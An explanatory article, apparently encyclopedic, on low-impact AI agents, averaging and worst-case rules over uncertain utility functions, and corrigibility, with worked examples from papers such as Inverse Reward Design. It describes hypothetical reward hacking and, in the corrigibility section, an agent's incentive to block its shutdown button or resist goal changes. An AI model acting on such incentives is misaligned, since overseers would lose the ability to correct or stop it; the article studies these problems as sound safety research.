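# Low-impact AI agents built on many or uncertain utility functions, and how they differ from corrigible agents

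## The problem: an agent with a narrow goal and an unknown true one

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its designers have to state that goal in a form a machine can use, and the stated goal is usually narrower than what they want. Two kinds of design are meant to make this gap less dangerous. A low-impact agent does its task while changing little else that matters. Some versions measure "what matters" with a large set of utility functions, because one of them may be close to what people want. A corrigible agent lets its operators correct it or shut it down, and does not manipulate them. Both designs are described in terms from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

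### Rewards, utilities and Q-values

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent that maximises expected utility takes the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. A reward function similarly assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent tries to collect a large total over time. Writers on low impact switch freely between the two.

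A factory robot might earn a reward of 1 for every widget it makes. The *state* is everything about the factory that affects what can happen next, such as whether the conveyor belt works. The *actions* are what the robot can do: run the belt at normal speed and make one widget an hour, run it at triple speed, or stand still. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "normal speed whenever the belt works".

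Most reinforcement learning also *discounts* the future. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a widget made an hour from now is worth 0.9 as much as one made now, a widget made in two hours 0.81 as much, and so on. One widget an hour forever, starting now, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

The *Q-value* of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of everything that follows if the agent acts optimally from then on. Where the action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$,

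$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Suppose triple speed yields three widgets this hour and wrecks the belt for good. Its Q-value is 3, because the robot can make no more widgets afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, normal speed scores 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the robot spares the belt. At 0.5 it wrecks the belt, because doing so now is worth 3, while an hour at normal speed followed by wrecking it is worth 2.5. The robot protects its equipment only for the sake of future widgets, which count for less when the discount factor is lower. Researchers often set the factor much nearer to 1. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) used 0.996 by default, which makes a steady reward of 1 worth 250. Its agents did not know the Q-values in advance, so they kept an estimate for each pair of state and action, and after every step moved it towards the right-hand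 side of the equation.

### What the proxy leaves out

The widget count is a *proxy*, a specified goal that the robot pursues in place of what the owners want. The *true utility* is the unknown function that would score outcomes correctly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gives a factory example of what it might contain: assemble widgets, but don't spill the paint, break the conveyor belt, injure workers, etc. The difficulty is specifying everything that "etc." covers.

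Suppose a shelf of paint stands in the robot's way, and knocking it over opens a shorter route that permanently raises output from 1 widget an hour to 1.1. At a discount factor of 0.9, knocking the shelf over now is worth 11 and waiting one more hour to do it is worth 10.9, so the robot floods the floor with paint to gain a tenth of a widget. The proxy utility has no penalty for the spill, so even a tiny gain is enough to make the robot cause it. If the true utility subtracts 50 for the flood, the owners end up at −39, while a robot that never touched the shelf would have given them 10. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an early research agenda for the field, drew attention to this problem, arguing that a designer who asks for "perform task X" usually means something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

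*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model to examine how general this danger is. In the model, people value several attributes that share a constraint, so more of one eventually means less of another. The robot's proxy goal includes only some of these attributes. As long as an omitted attribute is above its lowest possible level, the robot can lower it a little and use what that frees to increase an included one. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

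Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. As a proxy for the total, the designers reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5. The proxy keeps rising after that, so the system continues to roughly 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the proxy is at its maximum and the total, 14.1, is lower than at the start.

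The damage in that example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it can be unbounded under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad, as tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives true utility below any given level. The theorem concerns optimisation carried to its end and does not establish when true utility starts to fall, so a weak robot, or one that stops early, may do only good.

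In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a stricter test, under which a proxy is "hackable" if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such pair exists, and the omission is harmless. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, though the owner would prefer the latter. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are compared, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions treats all policies as equal. They acknowledge that this standard is demanding, since such a pair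 may exist without training ever moving from the better policy to the worse. As evidence of what happens in training, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant. For example, a counter that adds five widgets to every day's tally is always wrong, but the error changes no decision. Errors matter when they affect the behaviour that optimisation leads to. They often do, because designers choose a proxy for how well it tracks the true reward under ordinary behaviour, and a strong optimiser departs from ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds on this observation by defining reward hacking as what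 happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the ordinary behaviour did. Language models show the same pattern. Their developers train them against a learned model of human preference, which is also a proxy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which continued optimisation against such a model eventually lowered the score that a better model gave.

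A designer can try to repair a narrow goal by adding the missing items, but the list has to grow with the power of the system. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers three modest goals: making paperclips, filtering the spam in an account, and curing one person's cancer. A weak system would do each of these roughly as intended. A very powerful one could take over the Earth's resources to make paperclips, shut down the internet to stop the spam, or kill the patient to get rid of the cancer cells. The designer would then have to forbid killing, then imprisoning people, then add clauses about happiness and free will, and so on. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) connects this difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how to specify everything that an action does *not* change. The paper also notes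 that patching the reward after each mishap does not prevent side effects that the designer has neither seen nor foreseen.

Patching can also come too late. *Conservative Agency*, by Turner and colleagues, describes reward design as a repeated game in which the designers specify a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct it. If a robot goes to the wrong place in one round, it can go to the right place in the next, but if it breaks expensive equipment, even an immediate correction to the reward won't undo the damage.

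### Limiting what the agent changes

One response is to restrain change in general instead of listing everything that matters. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, and has a suitable proxy for the rest, can raise the proxy only by raising true utility. But when the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, this constraint prevents the robot from improving anything. True utility doesn't fall to 14.1, but it can't reach 20 either.

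In practice nobody can keep an agent from changing anything, so the definitions are looser. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with the AI to one in which no one ever successfully turned it on. The AI has low impact if the two worlds are "not too dissimilar". In *Low-impact agency* (2023), a review of the subject, Naiff and Goel split the definition into three parts: a baseline situation to compare the agent's effects with, a measure of the difference, and a model the agent uses to predict what its actions will do. Most designs then subtract a penalty for impact from the agent's score.

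The restraint must still let the agent do its task. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) with a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase and lose only a little time, so breaking it is a side effect. But an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A flat ban on irreversible acts would forbid breaking either the vase or the eggs. A penalty of the right size outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

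Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an early version in about 2012 under the name "reduced impact". In his post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he asked readers to help him formalize the intuition that the world would look much the same without a low-impact AI. He valued the idea because it "gives us time to correct errors", but did not offer it as a complete solution to AI safety. A follow-up a year later, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same idea "domesticity".

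Designers who cannot write down the true utility function may find it much easier to specify "change little" than "do nothing bad". Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted brooms multiply and flood the house in order to fill one cauldron. To rule that out by listing harms, the designer needs to know which harms matter, and that knowledge is complicated and depends heavily on human values. A general preference for low impact might have a simple core that a machine could learn from a manageable amount of training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that such a preference can be expected to help on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people have chosen and random disruption tends to make it worse.

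This simplicity is still only a hope. Taylor et al. (2016) considered the instruction to find a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic", and observed that naïve attempts to formalise such goals usually reward unintended behaviour. Naiff and Goel doubt that impact can be measured without any reference to human values. They point out that if impact were measured by displaced mass, the death of everyone on Earth would be trivial compared with a slight shift in the planets' orbits.

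### Accepting correction

The other response is for people to oversee the system. The recommender's operators could watch the feed and, once all four attributes reach 5, switch the system off or change its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that such intervention can guarantee steady improvement for a time if certain conditions hold. The robot must not simply destroy resources, and it must change the world slowly enough for people to react. At each stage, the proxy must include the attributes that people then care about most. The robot must also let the operators intervene.

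By default it has a reason not to. The widget robot expects about 10 units of reward if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. Any way of blocking the switch that costs it less than 10 widgets is therefore worth taking. The same reasoning covers changes to its goal, since a robot that someone has reprogrammed to protect the paint will make fewer widgets. Understanding that the owners meant something else does not help, because the robot scores its options by the goal it has. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, made this the starting point of their paper, and asked what an agent without such incentives would look like. At the least, they proposed, a corrigible agent

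- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, which must be corrigible in their turn.

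The idea came from discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chiefly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the paper's four authors. Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience, suggested the word.

Soares and colleagues reduced the problem to a single button so that they could study it mathematically. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press. It should also have no incentive to cause the press, because an agent with too large a reward for shutting down might misbehave on purpose to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. It should build other agents only insofar as they obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its ordinary goal. None of the utility functions examined in the paper met all five requirements.

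Corrigibility requires less of designers at the outset than a full statement of human values would. They can build an agent without knowing the true utility, as long as they can recognise its mistakes and the agent still lets them correct it.

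## Why averaging over possible utilities does not by itself make an agent cautious

An agent that does not know the true utility function can assign a probability to each candidate. The simplest way for it to choose an action is the *averaging rule*, under which it scores each action by every candidate, weights each score by that candidate's probability, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum. This is ordinary expected utility, applied to uncertainty about values as well as facts.

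The rule can produce careful behaviour. In the paint example, the widget robot gains 1 unit by knocking over the shelf (11 instead of 10). If it assigns a 3% probability to a utility function that subtracts 50 for the flood, the expected loss is 1.5, so it leaves the shelf alone. Any probability above 2% is enough. But this robot's designers have told it that floods may be bad and that nobody wants one. An agent may instead know only that its proxy is wrong somewhere, not in which direction.

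### How the errors cancel

Write $U$ for the true utility, $V$ for the proxy and $W$ for the error, so that $U = V + W$. The agent knows $V$ and has a probability $p(W)$ for each possible error. Suppose these probabilities are symmetric about zero, so that every error $W$ is exactly as likely as its opposite, $-W$. The expected true utility of an action $a$ is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[U(a)] &= \sum_W p(W)\,\bigl(V(a)+W(a)\bigr)\\
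&= V(a)\sum_W p(W) + \sum_W p(W)\,W(a)\\
&= V(a) + \sum_W p(W)\,W(a)\\
&= V(a).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line separates the proxy from the error. The third uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. In the last step, the remaining sum is zero because each term $p(W)\,W(a)$ cancels with another of the same size and opposite sign. This holds for every action, so the action with the highest expected true utility is the one with the highest proxy score. The agent therefore maximises the proxy just as it would if it were certain the proxy was correct.

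Suppose action A scores 10 on the proxy, but its true utility is either 1,000 higher or 1,000 lower, at even odds. Action B scores 9, and that score is exact. A is really worth 1,010 or −990, which averages 10, so the averaging rule picks A and accepts an even chance of disaster for one extra point. Errors of a million would not change the choice. (A rule that judged each action by its worst case would compare −990 with 9 and pick B.)

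A small shift in the odds does change the agent's choice. If the bad error has a probability of 50.1%, A's average falls to 8 and the agent switches to B.

People who worry about proxies usually believe in some such asymmetry. Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Telling the agent even this much breaks the symmetry. Suppose it knows that A, the action the proxy scores highest, is no better than the default, B. Then A cannot be worth 1,010, so it must be worth −990, and the agent picks B. This fix is narrow, though. If we add a third action that scores 9.9, with its own independent error of plus or minus 1,000, the agent takes it, because the warning covered only the highest-scoring action.

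*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) tested how often optimising a proxy ends up lowering the true reward. The researchers generated many small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states. For each world they drew a true reward and a series of proxies, then optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They explain this geometrically. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When optimisation reaches a wall of the solid, it has to follow the wall, which can lead away from the true reward. The proxies were blends of the true reward and a second, randomly drawn one, so the 19.3% figure is weak evidence about proxies that people design with care. The figure also includes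 cases where the true reward fell from its peak but still ended higher than it started.

The cancellation depends, too, on what the errors scatter around. In the derivation, the true utility scatters evenly around the proxy. Suppose instead that the proxy is a noisy reading that scatters evenly around the true utility, as exam marks scatter around what students know. The highest readings then tend to be lucky ones. A Bayesian agent, which combines each reading with what it believed beforehand, marks them down. If both the true utilities and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero, a reading of $v$ implies an expected true utility of

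$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid V=v] = v\,\frac{s_U^2}{s_U^2+s_E^2},$$

where $s_U$ is the standard deviation of true utilities and $s_E$ that of the noise. Let $s_U$ be 10, and let the noise in A's score have a standard deviation of 1,000. A's 10 shrinks to about 0.001, while B's exact 9 stays at 9. The averaging rule now picks B.

*AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, works through several cases of this kind. When noise varies from action to action, expected true utility rises with the proxy score only up to a point and then falls, because the highest scores are mostly noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that whether optimising a measure backfires depends critically on the tails of the gap between the measure and the goal. Backfiring is more likely when the tails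 are long, meaning that huge errors are not very rare. An averaging agent can allow for this only if its designers have given it a reasonably accurate model of those tails.

### When uncertainty changes the choice

With a list of distinct candidates, the same rule may hedge between them or commit entirely to one. Suppose a factory can make 100 widgets and the owner wants either red ones or blue ones. The robot thinks red is 50.1% likely. If each widget of the right colour is worth 1, an all-red run has an expected value of 50.1 and an even split has 50, so the robot makes no blue widgets. A person choosing a policy before knowing which colour would turn out more likely could reasonably agree to this, even though it looks reckless, because backing the more likely colour is never worse on average than splitting the run.

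If returns diminish, the robot hedges. Suppose $n$ widgets of the right colour are worth $\sqrt{n}$. An all-red run then has an expected value of 0.501 × √100 = 5.01, while an even split is worth √50, or about 7.07, whichever colour is right. The robot therefore divides the run almost equally. But diminishing returns give less protection as one colour becomes more likely. If red is 90% likely, the best run contains about 99 red widgets and 1 blue.

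Averaging can also favor a compromise between the candidate utility functions. A two-tone widget worth 0.6 under either candidate beats a red one, whose expected value is 0.501. If the two-tone widget is worth only 0.4, the robot chooses red. When increasing utility under one candidate reduces it under another, the averaging rule may actively reduce utility under the less likely candidate.

The true utility can also have too little influence on the agent's choice because it is hard to satisfy. If a day's work earns 100 points under the red candidate but only 10 under the blue, the robot makes red widgets even when blue is 80% likely, since 0.2 × 100 is more than 0.8 × 10. Putting both candidates on a scale from 0 to 1 fixes this, although every standard way of rescaling introduces distortions. Rescaling also doesn't help if the true utility starts with too low a probability. This is a real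 danger because what people want is complicated and learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses.

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Stuart Armstrong argues that designers can write this sort of knowledge into the average and get a cautious agent. He sorts the variables that might matter into three groups:

- some are valuable roughly in proportion to their amount;
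- some are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and without them the first group counts for nothing;
- some, such as a measure of suffering, become disastrous if they fall below zero.

The agent does not know which variables in each group really matter. If only one of ten candidate variables is really necessary, losing any one of them reduces the expected value of the first group by a tenth. The agent will accept that loss only if it raises the first group by more than about 11%. In the third group, the penalty grows exponentially. A variable at −10 lowers utility by about 22,000 if it matters, or by about 2,200 in expectation if there is a one-in-ten chance that it does. Getting the one-in-ten figure wrong rescales these penalties and usually does limited damage, but forgetting a variable or putting it in the wrong group can be ruinous. The averaging agent is cautious here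 because Armstrong gave it utility functions that drop sharply when certain variables are lost or become very negative.

### Waiting to learn

An averaging agent has a separate reason for caution if it expects to learn more about the true utility. Suppose a kitchen robot has enough dough for either a cake or avocado toast, and thinks its owner is equally likely to want either. The right dish is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so cooking now has an expected value of 0.5. If the owner will name the dish tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.9 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the robot waits. The extra value of being able to make either dish later is called *option value*.

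If the owner is never going to say, waiting a day only delays the guess. It is worth 0.45, so the robot cooks at once. More generally, if the owner answers tomorrow with probability $q$ and otherwise never does, waiting is worth

$$0.9\,\bigl(q + 0.5\,(1-q)\bigr),$$

which exceeds 0.5 only when $q$ is greater than 1/9. The robot is just as unsure about the dish in all these cases. Its patience depends on how much it expects to learn.

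The kitchen is a simplified version of one in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021). In the paper, an agent has conflicting evidence about what Alice wants. She says she wants the healthy toast, but her past choices suggest cake. At least one source must be misleading, so the agent should fall back on a broader distribution over rewards and gather more evidence as it acts. It cannot settle every question before acting, and Krasheninnikov et al. remark that nobody would be happy with a household robot that had to learn how to paint the walls before it could bake a cake.

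An agent that planned perfectly would weigh immediate reward, learning and option value together. The available methods for doing so were expensive to run and worked only in settings where option value was not a concern. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore studied option value separately, by adding a penalty for losing it. For each possible reward $r$, the penalty measures how far an action lowers what the agent could still achieve, compared with doing nothing (written $\varnothing$), and then averages over the rewards:

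$$\text{Impact}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[\max\bigl(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\bigr)\bigr].$$

The agent subtracts the penalty only when it chooses its next action, not when it calculates a plan's value. It can therefore begin a plan whose later steps would close off options, then stop when it reaches them. With one source favouring cake and the other toast, the intended behaviour was to make dough, which both dishes need, and then wait. Two versions of this method were the best at keeping one dish from overriding the other, though they occasionally did nothing instead of making dough. These agents never received further information about the reward, so their restraint came from the penalty rather than any prospect of learning.

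An agent also stops learning eventually. In *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong reports that Wei Dai worried about what would happen under Armstrong's approach once an AI had resolved all its uncertainty about human values. Agents that defer to people as a source of information face the same question. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses a related case, where some uncertainty remains but the agent can't get any evidence that would reduce it. The agent can't keep investigating forever, or it would use a galaxy's resources to learn ever finer details of human preference. At some point it stops and puts all its effort into maximising the average of the remaining candidate utility functions.

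### When the true utility is missing or outvoted

Demski doubts that this final average is safe to maximise. A weighted average of slightly wrong utility functions is also slightly wrong, and it is unclear why strongly optimising the average would be safe when strongly optimising its components is not. The usual defence is that an agent can do no better than maximise expected utility given its beliefs, but this reassures others only if those beliefs are good. The standard guarantees for Bayesian learning often assume *realizability*, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski considers this unrealistic, because an agent is a small part of the world and the world is far more complicated than any distribution it can use. People may not even have a single true utility function that could be among the agent's hypotheses.

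In another kitchen test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave one source a strong reward for cake, the other a strong reward for toast, and both a weak reward for pasta, which uses flour directly. If both strong rewards are mistakes, the owner wants pasta and the agent should save the flour. Only the agents whose distribution included that possibility saved it. But a broader distribution also gives less guidance. If the sources are right that pasta is never the best choice, the agent should use the flour to make dough.

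An agent that averages over candidate utilities can completely sacrifice the true one, even when it is on the list. Suppose each candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.4. An outcome worth 0 to the true utility and 1 to all the others averages 0.6, so the agent prefers it to a compromise worth 0.55 to every candidate. Demski's point is that a candidate's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the results. Only a weight above one half rules out total sacrifice, because fully satisfying that candidate then scores higher than any outcome worth 0 to it. In practice, plausible candidates overlap, which makes the worst case less likely. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them, with each raised to the power of its weight, would also prevent total sacrifice, because a single zero makes the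 whole product zero.

Armstrong agreed about realizability in his reply. His research defines the desired utility as the result of a specified procedure for constructing a person's preferences, which puts it on the list by definition, provided the list is enormous. He also objected that the one-half threshold assumes the true utility is roughly proportional to resources. If the true utility drops steeply when something vital disappears, a smaller weight can protect it. In the example above, if the true utility of the bad outcome is −100 instead of 0, that outcome's average utility falls to −39.4, and the compromise has the higher average.

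Another participant in the discussion proposed a weaker requirement than realizability. For every plan that people's actual preferences would rule out, the list need only contain at least one candidate utility function that also rules it out. The disagreement between candidates would prompt the agent to ask its overseer before going ahead. Demski answered that the list may contain such a candidate, but the others can still outweigh it once asking is no longer worthwhile. The candidates give fairly similar scores to familiar plans, because people have given feedback on those plans. A powerful search for the highest average score will also consider unfamiliar plans, where the scores diverge, and may choose one that scores extremely high on most candidates and terribly on a few.

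The AI Safety Camp team took a position between these two. With an ideal distribution, averaging would account for every overestimate in the proxy. But a real agent has only an estimate of that distribution, so the average it maximises is also a proxy. The team hoped that it would still be a better proxy to maximise than the original.

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a philosophical critique of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, examines how much harm results when a proxy omits something people value. Neth accepts their result that full optimisation of a proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, but disputes their account of when this is bad. In his example, people value the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 3, optimisation raises happiness to about 4.25 and lowers beauty to 0, which is a loss. If both start at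 2, it ends at the same place, which is a small gain. The original theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it cannot go below 0. The theorem also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can clearly do damage in those cases too.

Neth offers two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable state keeps some omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This second condition is stricter than necessary. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender system example, the total fell from 16 to 14.1, yet the example fails Actual Balance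 because a feed with no diversity and the other three attributes at about 5.8 would have totalled 17.3.

If every candidate utility function omits an attribute, their average omits it too, and maximising that average drives the attribute to its minimum. Neth similarly argues that when a system has to do well on several proxies at once, all the proxies may leave out what nobody can measure. In his 2021 defence of averaging, Armstrong concedes that if an AI's target refers only to world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will make it care about happiness.

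## Planning for the worst of the plausible utilities

An agent with several candidate utility functions can judge each action by its value under the least favourable candidate, rather than by its average value. This protects a candidate whose low score would be outweighed in an average. In the earlier example, one outcome is worth 0 under the true utility and 1 under all the others, while a compromise is worth 0.55 under every candidate. A worst-case agent chooses the compromise, however little weight the true utility has.

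### Maximin and minimax regret

*Maximin*, also called the worst-case rule, scores each action by the lowest utility that any candidate assigns to it, and picks the action with the highest score. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of candidates, the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_a \min_{U\in\mathcal{U}} U(a).$$

*Minimax regret* compares actions by what the agent stands to miss. The regret of an action under a candidate is the difference between the best utility available under that candidate and the utility of the action taken. The agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

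$$\arg\min_a \max_{U\in\mathcal{U}} \Bigl[\max_{a'} U(a') - U(a)\Bigr].$$

The two rules lead to different choices in the earlier example, where A's proxy score is either 1,000 too high or 1,000 too low and B's is exact.

| Action | Utility if the error is good | Utility if the error is bad | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,010 | −990 | −990 | 999 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1,001 |

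Maximin picks B, but minimax regret picks A by two points, because wrongly choosing B forgoes 1,001 and wrongly choosing A loses 999. Minimax regret favors the cautious option only when the possible loss is bigger than the possible gain. If A could be worth 10 or −990 but never 1,010, B's largest regret would fall to 1 and the agent would choose B.

Neither rule uses probabilities. Maximin picks B even if the bad error has a one-in-a-million chance, and minimax regret picks A even if the bad error is 99% likely. Minimax regret also depends on which other actions are available. Suppose we add an action C, worth −2,000 if A's error is good and 100 if it is bad. The agent won't choose C, whose largest regret is 3,010. But adding C raises A's largest regret to 1,090 and leaves B's at 1,001, so the agent switches from A to B.

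Maximin's choice then depends on which candidates are in the set. If the set contains every possible utility function, each action (including doing nothing) gets the lowest possible score from some candidate, so maximin gives no basis for choosing between them. If the set is too narrow, the agent's caution doesn't cover harms that every candidate ignores. For example, if B floods the floor and no candidate counts floods, B's worst-case score is still 9. The same objection about omitted utilities applies to averaging.

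### Treating the stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to get the candidates from the proxy itself. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, on dirt paths where possible and not across the grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass. She doesn't think to mention lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally has no reason to avoid it. The robot can instead treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, given that she wrote it with particular maps in mind.

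The method describes a route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses. A list of weights $w$ gives the value of each feature, so the reward for the route is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Alice has true weights $w^*$ in mind but writes down proxy weights $\tilde w$ for the training map $\tilde M$. The model assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights:

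$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of routes the robot would take on the training map if it followed the proxy, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. If one proxy would earn a true reward of 5 and another 3, at $\beta = 1$ she is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely to write the better one.

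The robot then applies Bayes' rule to infer the true weights. If $\tilde\phi$ stands for the average features of the routes that Alice's proxy produces in training, the posterior is

$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief about the weights $w$. $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy that Alice could have written. Without it, weights that assign a high reward to every route would seem to explain any proxy well. Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly means solving a planning problem for each possible proxy, so the researchers approximated it, either with a random sample of proxies or by treating the proxy as $\beta$ demonstrations by Alice of how to behave on the training map.

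Suppose the training route crosses eight dirt cells and one grass cell and ends at the target. Its true reward is $8w_{\text{dirt}} + w_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{target}}$. The weight on lava doesn't appear in this sum. It doesn't affect $\tilde Z$ either, because no proxy could have sent the robot over lava on that map. So the robot learns about dirt and grass but remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

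Uncertainty about a utility function can cancel out when an agent averages over the possibilities. Suppose the lava weight could be anything from −10 to 10, with an average of 0, and driving through one lava cell lets a robot avoid five dirt cells, each of which lowers its reward by 1. A robot that averages drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weights from the posterior and planned for the worst of them, so a robot facing a possible weight of −10 would go around.

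Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava that was always zero in training. A second version tested reward hacking with two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The robot couldn't tell from training which sensor Alice meant to reward, so it cautiously went to targets on which both agreed. In both versions, their robots touched lava in a smaller fraction of runs than one that followed the proxy literally.

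A harder version removed the terrain labels. The robot saw each cell as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and lava had no feature of its own. When Alice's proxy was a linear function of the raw numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the cautious robot still avoided lava well. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier mistook some lava cells for targets, so the robot had to work out both what Alice wanted and which classifications to distrust.

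The robot in these tests avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. It is safe only if its prior includes something close to the true reward. For instance, if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighting of them would express what Alice thinks of each terrain. The model also assumes that designers make simple, independent errors, but real designers may make the same mistake systematically.

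### Comparing utilities on different scales

Worst-case planning also requires a way to compare scores from different candidate utility functions. Suppose a robot has two candidates, X and Y, and can take a fast route or a slow one.

| Route | Utility under X | Utility under Y | Y with 5 added | Y multiplied by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Slow | 4 | 3 | 8 | 12 |

With the original numbers, maximin picks the slow route because its worst score is 3, while the fast route's is 1. Adding 5 to all of Y's scores doesn't change the preferences Y represents, but it raises the worst scores to 6 for the fast route and 4 for the slow one, so maximin now picks the fast route.

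Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't affect minimax regret, which uses only differences in utility. The fast route's largest regret is 2 and the slow route's is 6, with or without the extra 5. But multiplying Y by 4 raises the fast route's largest regret to 8, so the agent switches to the slow route. Averaging has the same weakness, as the earlier example of red and blue widgets showed. The preferences that X and Y express don't determine how many points of X are worth a point of Y, so the designer has to decide.

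Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the problem of the added constant in Lavaland. If every candidate scores one particular action as zero, a maximin agent keeps to that action unless all the candidates prefer the alternative. Yet the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. The researchers tried three reference points:

- fixing the value of the starting state at zero, which makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is;
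- fixing the value of the average training features at zero, which makes it try to reproduce what it would have encountered in training;
- comparing each route with all the other routes available under the same candidate.

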